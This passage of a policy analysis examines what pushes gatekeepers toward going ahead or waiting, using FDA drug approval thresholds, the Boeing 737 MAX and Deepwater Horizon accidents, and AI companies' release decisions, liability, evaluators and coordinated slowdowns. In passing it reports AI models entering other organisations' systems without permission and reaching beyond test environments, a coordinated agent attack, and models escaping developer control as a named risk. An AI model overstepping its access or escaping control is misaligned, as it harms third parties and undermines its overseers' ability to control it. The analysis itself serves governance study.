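Let *P* be the probability, after the trial, that the drug works. Let *c*₁ be the cost per patient of approving a useless drug and *c*₂ the cost per patient of rejecting a useful one. The number of patients affects both costs equally, so it drops out. The regulator should approve the drug when the expected cost of rejecting it is greater than the expected cost of approving it:

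*P* × *c*₂ > (1 − *P*) × *c*₁, which is the same as *P* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Montazerhodjat and Lo take *c*₂ from US statistics on how much death and disability a disease causes per patient, on a scale where 1 means death. They set *c*₁ to 0.07, the average harm from medical treatment, for every drug. They also assume that before the trial a drug is as likely to work as not. The table gives their results for two cancers, and its third row shows the result of applying the rule above to their values of *c*₁ and *c*₂.

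| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rejecting a useful drug (*c*₂) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Cost of approving a useless drug (*c*₁) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Approve if the chance that it works is above | 9% | 58% |
| Best number of patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Share of useless drugs that should pass | 27.9% | 1.2% |

Patients with pancreatic cancer have little to lose from a drug that fails, so it makes sense to approve drugs for them on weaker evidence. Prostate cancer does less damage per patient, partly because good treatments exist, so the side effects of an ineffective drug matter more. The method also accounts for how each extra patient in a trial delays a useful drug for everyone else, which is why the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the best one for prostate cancer.

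By this measure, the usual 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. Pharmalot describes the FDA's general stance as cautious, and quotes Lo as saying that desperate patients see the matter differently from regulators. But the standard is poor evidence that fear of blame made the FDA strict. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the 2.5% figure to other industries, especially manufacturing, and the FDA may apply it to every disease simply by convention. The results also rest on the false assumption that all drugs are equally harmful.

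The same reasoning produced the 0.5% break-even risk in the earlier hypothetical case. Drug regulators can estimate the costs from death and disability records and the probability that a drug works from a controlled trial, while an AI gatekeeper has to guess both.

### Two accidents in which saving time had a price

Manufacturers and oil companies earn money from a project only if they go ahead with it. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

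After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee published their final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It describes heavy pressure on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, keep to the schedule and hold down costs. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines time and money. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

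In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft. The committee's staff also found that Boeing employees had discussed playing down MCAS as a new function, because emphasising it could mean more certification work and training.

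Southwest's first order was for 150 MAX aircraft, so a training requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million in discounts. The crashes and the grounding that followed cost it about $20 billion. On those two figures, the training was worth paying for if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.75 percentage points. The requirement would really have cost more than the discounts, since some airlines might have bought the Airbus instead, and nobody at Boeing knew the $20 billion figure in 2012. Still, Boeing paid a great deal for the harm, so an externality can't be the whole explanation. The discount was a definite sum in a contract, but nobody had estimated the cost of the risk indicated by the test pilot's ten seconds.

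After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash. When the aircraft returned to service 20 months later, the FAA required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

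In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The blowout killed eleven workers and, by the government's estimate, released nearly five million barrels of oil. The presidential commission reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, or about $1.4 million for each day of delay. On the day of the blowout, BP sent home a team of contractors who were on the rig to test the cement that sealed the well, which saved time and a $128,000 fee.

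The commission listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that had increased the risk. In every case they had a safer alternative, and in seven the riskier choice clearly saved time. The commission did not conclude that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money, but it found no sign that the companies had systematically analyzed the risks of any of the nine decisions. People on the rig could therefore see how much time they were saving but had no comparable estimate of the added danger.

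A list drawn up after an accident has the same weakness as the news reports about chatbots. It leaves out the crews that skip tests and finish their wells safely, and many choices that save time are good ones. The commission did find a usable earlier warning. Four months before the blowout, a very similar accident nearly happened on a North Sea rig owned by Transocean, which also owned the Deepwater Horizon. Transocean never properly passed the lesson on to the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

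### What decides the direction of the pressure

In these fields, the pressure depends on who gains from going ahead, whether the victims can trace their harm to the decision, and who investigates afterwards.

| Decision | Gain from going ahead | Who can trace the harm | Who investigates | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review with no deadline | Little for the agency | Patients whom an approved drug injures | Doctors, courts and the FDA | Wait |
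| FDA review near a deadline | Fees and a good record on timing | The same patients, often years later | The same | Approve |
| Publishing a protein structure | Credit for being first | Scientists who need a better model | Later teams | Publish |
| The 737 MAX and the BP well | Sales, or cheaper drilling | Victims of a crash or blowout | Official investigators | Go ahead |
| Releasing an AI model | Sales and a lead over rivals | Some victims of an attack, few chatbot users | Companies, reporters and courts | Release |

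The gain from going ahead seems to matter most in these decisions. Boeing and BP could be sure that a disaster would have named victims and an official inquiry, but this didn't make them careful enough. When Congress introduced the deadlines, the timing of the FDA's decisions changed, although the people a bad drug would harm and the people who would investigate it stayed the same. Two famous accidents can't show how often companies resist the pressure to go ahead, though. Flying is very safe partly because investigators examine each crash and manufacturers must then fix what they find, so investigations may mainly affect the next decision.

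An AI company resembles Boeing more than the FDA. It makes money by releasing products, close rivals are trying to win its customers, and the people who approve its releases work for the company. Boeing employees likewise did much of the certification work on the MAX on the FAA's behalf. Before ChatGPT, Google was more like the FDA without deadlines.

After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and know who built the aircraft, and drug regulators collect reports of side effects. AI harm is often harder to trace, so the pressure to release is stronger than at Boeing. But an AI company can withdraw a model within a day, so a mistake that people notice quickly does less damage.

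AI companies also have less time to test. A ten-month review is short compared with the years a drug stays on the market, but OpenAI planned to replace Astra after about a month. A review as long as the FDA's would span the lifetimes of several models, so both society and the company would lose more from the delay. Even FDA reviewers, who had nothing to sell, approved more drugs, with worse safety records, as certain calendar dates approached. An outside reviewer with less time could still be more careful than a company that wants to sell the model.

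## What happens when rules change the cost of delay or of harm

When Congress gave the FDA more to lose by missing new deadlines, approvals bunched just before those deadlines. Rules for AI companies could instead reduce the pressure to release quickly, by making companies lose less when they delay or more when they release something harmful. Most of these rules are too new to have produced evidence like the FDA's, so the case for them still rests mainly on how they are expected to work.

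### Thresholds set before launch week

A company that writes a safety threshold long before it needs one has no launch date to protect and doesn't know how close its rivals will be. The clearest case of such a threshold delaying a release is OpenAI's Astra. But a company can rewrite its threshold when keeping to it becomes difficult.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed the main promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could cause a catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the new version quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The company argues that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will set the pace.

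That is a good reason if rivals would release equally dangerous models anyway. But the new promise lapses when rivals are close, which is when a delay costs the company most. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic doesn't consider a few months a "significant" lead, the promise may hardly ever apply. Outsiders also can't check what a company believes about its own lead.

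The competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework depends on what a rival has done, which is easier to check. It also limits how far standards can fall, because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, though it could still drop nearly to the level of its least careful competitor. The sentence that Axios quotes from Anthropic's policy has no such limit, but Anthropic would still have to explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justified the risks. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards good enough, so that release didn't test the clause. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

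Max Tegmark, founder of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies brought the race on themselves by holding off regulation for years. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A company can try to influence a law while it is being drafted, but it can't change the law by itself in the week of a launch.

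In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the government to block dangerous models, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026). By October the company was showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. Under the draft, as described in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Safety advocates said these conditions would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a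 safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In the invented case, a $100 billion attack is far above the draft's limit, but it isn't clear that a 1% chance of one counts as an "imminent" risk. The draft sets the size of the damage in advance but not the probability, leaving lawyers to argue about that just before a launch. It also leaves out the 1,200 people a week whom a hasty chatbot release might harm, because their injuries wouldn't involve a weapon, attack or escape.

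Another kind of advance rule limits which costs a decision-maker may consider. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Directors who followed this rule in the invented case would ignore the company's lost sales and choose to wait.

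The rule is weaker in practice, because the chief executive normally decides on releases and the board only reviews them. Directors could also argue that sales serve the mission by paying for research. The wording of the mission can change too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI removed safety language from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

Altman has also postponed the pressure of a public share price. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who can also punish a late model, though less visibly.

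### Making the company pay

Liability and fines are meant to raise *s*, the share of the harm the company bears. Fortune reports that several lawsuits name both OpenAI and Altman as defendants, with allegations including negligence, wrongful death and assisted suicide. Suing the chief executive personally lets people attribute a harm to the gatekeeper, much as they would a missed launch date.

Liability works poorly when few victims know what hurt them. Suppose a flawed chatbot update harms 1,200 people a week for four weeks, and a court would award each of them $1 million. The total harm is $4.8 billion. If only one victim in a hundred can trace the harm to the update and sue, the company pays $48 million, far less than the $400 million it would lose by delaying the update.

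Courts can add punitive damages, but the US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. At that ratio, the 48 successful plaintiffs would receive $480 million in total. That would be just enough to make this company wait, but the company would still pay for only a tenth of the harm.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Futurism reported that Character.AI, an AI companion service once worth more than $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In December it announced a bid of a little over $32 million for its platform. The lawsuits may or may not have caused the bankruptcy, but any family that wins damages will have to share what is left with other creditors. The owners of a small company lose the same amount whether it owes $1 billion or $100 billion, so beyond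 some point a larger potential harm doesn't give them more reason to delay a release.

Fines avoid the problem of tracing victims, because a regulator can impose one when a company breaks a rule, even if nobody has shown an injury. Since August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so the maximum would be about $2 billion. (The law uses the previous year's turnover, so for a company growing this fast the real maximum is lower.)

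In the invented case, the maximum fine of $2 billion is five times the cost of the four-week delay, so a company that weighs the delay only against the fine would wait only if waiting reduced the chance of that fine by at least 20 percentage points. A company that meets every duty in the law could also release a harmful model without owing a fine.

The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale may be a stronger threat than a fine. If a company made 20% of its sales in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it 5% of a year's revenue, more than the largest possible fine. The company would also lose the money immediately and could estimate the loss in a launch memo.

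Amodei wants to keep ordinary liability alongside any new regulation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

Many of these cases could depend on what counts as reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected damage it would have prevented. In the invented case, four weeks of work prevents $300 million in expected damage. A court that counted the company's whole $400 million loss as the cost of the precaution would find no fault. A court that left out the $300 million in sales that only moves to rivals would count $100 million and find the company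 careless. Under the first method, the company could win simply because it had close competitors to take those sales.

OpenAI's record is weak evidence that lawsuits change what companies test. OpenAI added mental health emergencies to its standard tests after a family publicly blamed ChatGPT for a suicide. But reporters were investigating similar cases at the time, so the publicity might have had the same effect without a lawsuit.

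### Letting outsiders measure the harm

Courts and regulators can act only on harm that somebody has noticed, and companies have begun to report some of their own incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

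One incident can change how other companies see their own risk. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, both because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He acknowledged that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it. In the terms of the near-miss experiments, he treated the attack as a disaster that almost happened.

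A company that watches its models closely will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. If every report brings bad headlines, the careful company looks worse and has a reason to watch less. American aviation reduces this problem by having NASA, which can't punish anyone, collect confidential reports from pilots and others.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei's plan would have teams from organisations such as METR check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such teams, as OpenAI has done.

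Embedding evaluators would help most with dangers that arise before the release decision. The OpenAI executives who rejected the two employees' warning about monitoring also wanted the tests finished. An embedded evaluator could have reported the gap in monitoring to someone else, if the company's contract allowed it.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator the following year.

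Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment is good evidence that who pays an auditor affects both the measurements and the behaviour of the company being measured, although smoke is easier to measure than the risk of a cyberattack.

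On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino lists four layers of checks in the accord: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and must make sure the company fixes the problems found. This could help bad news reach the board even when an executive is trying to meet a launch date, but the accord created no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding.

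A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. If a company can keep improving a model during that time, the public gets a safer model. Qi's result suggests that mandatory waits can backfire if the company has to freeze the model. A wait that applied to every company would also prevent companies from losing sales to rivals that skipped it, but a voluntary wait can't guarantee this.

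Most of these measures address attacks and runaway models. Axios expects laws to protect chatbot users in distress by requiring companies to test whether a model pushes people towards self-harm. Tegmark thinks this could lead to broader testing requirements. Such a test would quantify the harm before release, which may be the only time anyone can see it clearly. A regulator would still have to set a pass mark and defend it against the kind of pressure that led Google's head of AI governance to suggest lowering one.

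### Waiting together

If every competitor waits, none of them loses sales to the others. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His plan begins with embedded evaluators because nobody would trust a slowdown without a way to verify it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and a limit on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China.

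In the invented case, the company loses $100 million by waiting even if every rival waits too, and up to $300 million more in sales to rivals that don't. If those sales divide among rivals in proportion to their size, the share of rivals that must also wait to make waiting worthwhile for the company depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

| Share of damage the company pays | Harm reduction it counts | Share of the rival market that must also wait |
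|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million | 33% |
| 75% | $225 million | 58% |
| 50% | $150 million | 83% |
| 25% | $75 million | Waiting never pays |

A company that pays for only a quarter of the damage would release even if all its rivals had stopped. Members of an agreement without liability would therefore have a reason to cheat, and the agreement could fail unless an evaluator caught them. Full liability without an agreement also failed in this case.

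OpenAI moved in the same direction. Altman told staff in September that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped rivals would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. On November 30, he and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew.

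In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests measuring such a limit by *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from lowering it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central idea that companies would agree not to cross a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated goal. Pachocki expects important new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Assuming natural logarithms, a model at that level gives the correct next piece a probability of about one half, on a geometric average.

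Davidmanheim objects that the companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 700 on the logarithmic scale. If one company's system cuts the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other's cuts it into 1,300, the first model's error per piece is 0.70, while the second's is 0.54 and seems to have crossed the limit long ago. Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, so a limit on error per piece would restrict Anthropic first. Scoring both models per letter of the same text would remove this distortion.

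Companies could get around the limit in other ways. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think the limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, partly because a company could build a very capable model that scores badly. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly. Pachocki himself mentions that the measure misses progress made after pretraining. Still, he published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. A company that expected no agreement would have had little reason to do that.

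An agreement to slow down may also be illegal, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree to offer customers less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that customers have sued the four companies, claiming that they coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of the customers' subscriptions. The customers don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit puts part of society's delay cost before a judge, including small losses from a late model that people would normally never notice.

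AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company already ahead could use a shared limit on pace to keep its lead. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several legal ways to do joint safety work. If he's right, they can share test methods now. Agreeing to delay products together is riskier, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

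In the White House accord, the six companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports that it limits speed. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

No Chinese developer signed. In the invented case, suppose there is a 50% chance that an outsider releases an equally dangerous model just as the four weeks begin. Waiting then prevents about $150 million in expected harm instead of $300 million, which is no more than society loses by the delay. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. The only concrete result he mentions is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents.

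### A one-page release memo

A company can change what its gatekeeper reads without a new law. The memo below lists the costs of waiting and of releasing in dollars, using the invented case and invented ranges.

| Item | Estimate and range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Release on January 12, or on February 9 after four more weeks of work on safeguards | |
| Cost of waiting to the company | $400 million ($100 million to $1.1 billion), including $300 million that goes to rivals | Sales after the last three launches |
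| Cost of waiting to the public | $150 million ($50 million to $600 million) | A guess |
| Chance of a $100 billion attack if released now | 1% (0.2% to 3%) | Five assessors working separately; no past cases |
| Share of that risk that waiting removes | 30% (10% to 50%) | What extra testing found before the last three launches |
| Harm that waiting prevents | $300 million ($20 million to $1.5 billion) | The two rows above, times $100 billion |
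| Break-even for the public | Waiting must remove 0.15 percentage points of risk; the estimate is 0.3 | Arithmetic |
| Harm without a price | Up to 4,800 people in distress get worse answers over four weeks | Test conversations |
| Owner | The head of safeguards, by name, for the harm estimates; the chief executive signs the decision, whichever it is | |
| Review date | January 26, or the day a rival releases a similar model; staff check the forecasts 90 days after release | |

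Chang and colleagues' experiments support stating the costs of both delay and harm in dollars. But players in the racing experiment responded little to exact risk figures, so the memo may help most when no competitor is about to launch.

Ranges may not protect readers from false confidence, because they swayed Chang and colleagues' participants as strongly as exact figures did. The right-hand column shows that the sales figure comes from three launches and the attack figure from five people's opinions. No experiment described here tested whether such a column makes readers more sceptical.

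The $300 million figure is also easy to manipulate. It is the product of three guesses, and lowering the chance of an attack to 0.4% would reverse the recommendation. Nobody could prove the lower figure wrong, so a manager who wants to launch could argue for it. It would help if the assessors wrote down their estimates before seeing the sales forecast and had no bonuses tied to sales. Showing the break-even figure also lets the gatekeeper focus the argument on whether four weeks of work removes that much risk.

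A company could improve that estimate with little effort by recording what each extra week of testing found, including when it found nothing. After a few launches, it would have real data. The chance of a disaster will stay a guess for much longer. The 90-day check can show whether the sales forecast was accurate, but three months without an attack would be almost no evidence about whether 1% was right.

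Requiring a signature for either choice follows Ritov and Baron's suggestion for removing the advantage of doing nothing. The idea is sensible, but as far as the public record shows, nobody has tested it on AI releases. The review date has a similar purpose. Without one, a hold can continue too long because no one wants to be the person who ended it, and a planned launch can go ahead because no one had an occasion to object.

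The company's lawyers may dislike the memo. If an attack happens, the victims' lawyers could obtain a page showing that the chief executive accepted in writing a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, which would look worse in court than "very unlikely". Liability could then encourage the vague wording that makes harm easy to overlook. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to write such a memo, so that a company couldn't protect itself by leaving the numbers out.
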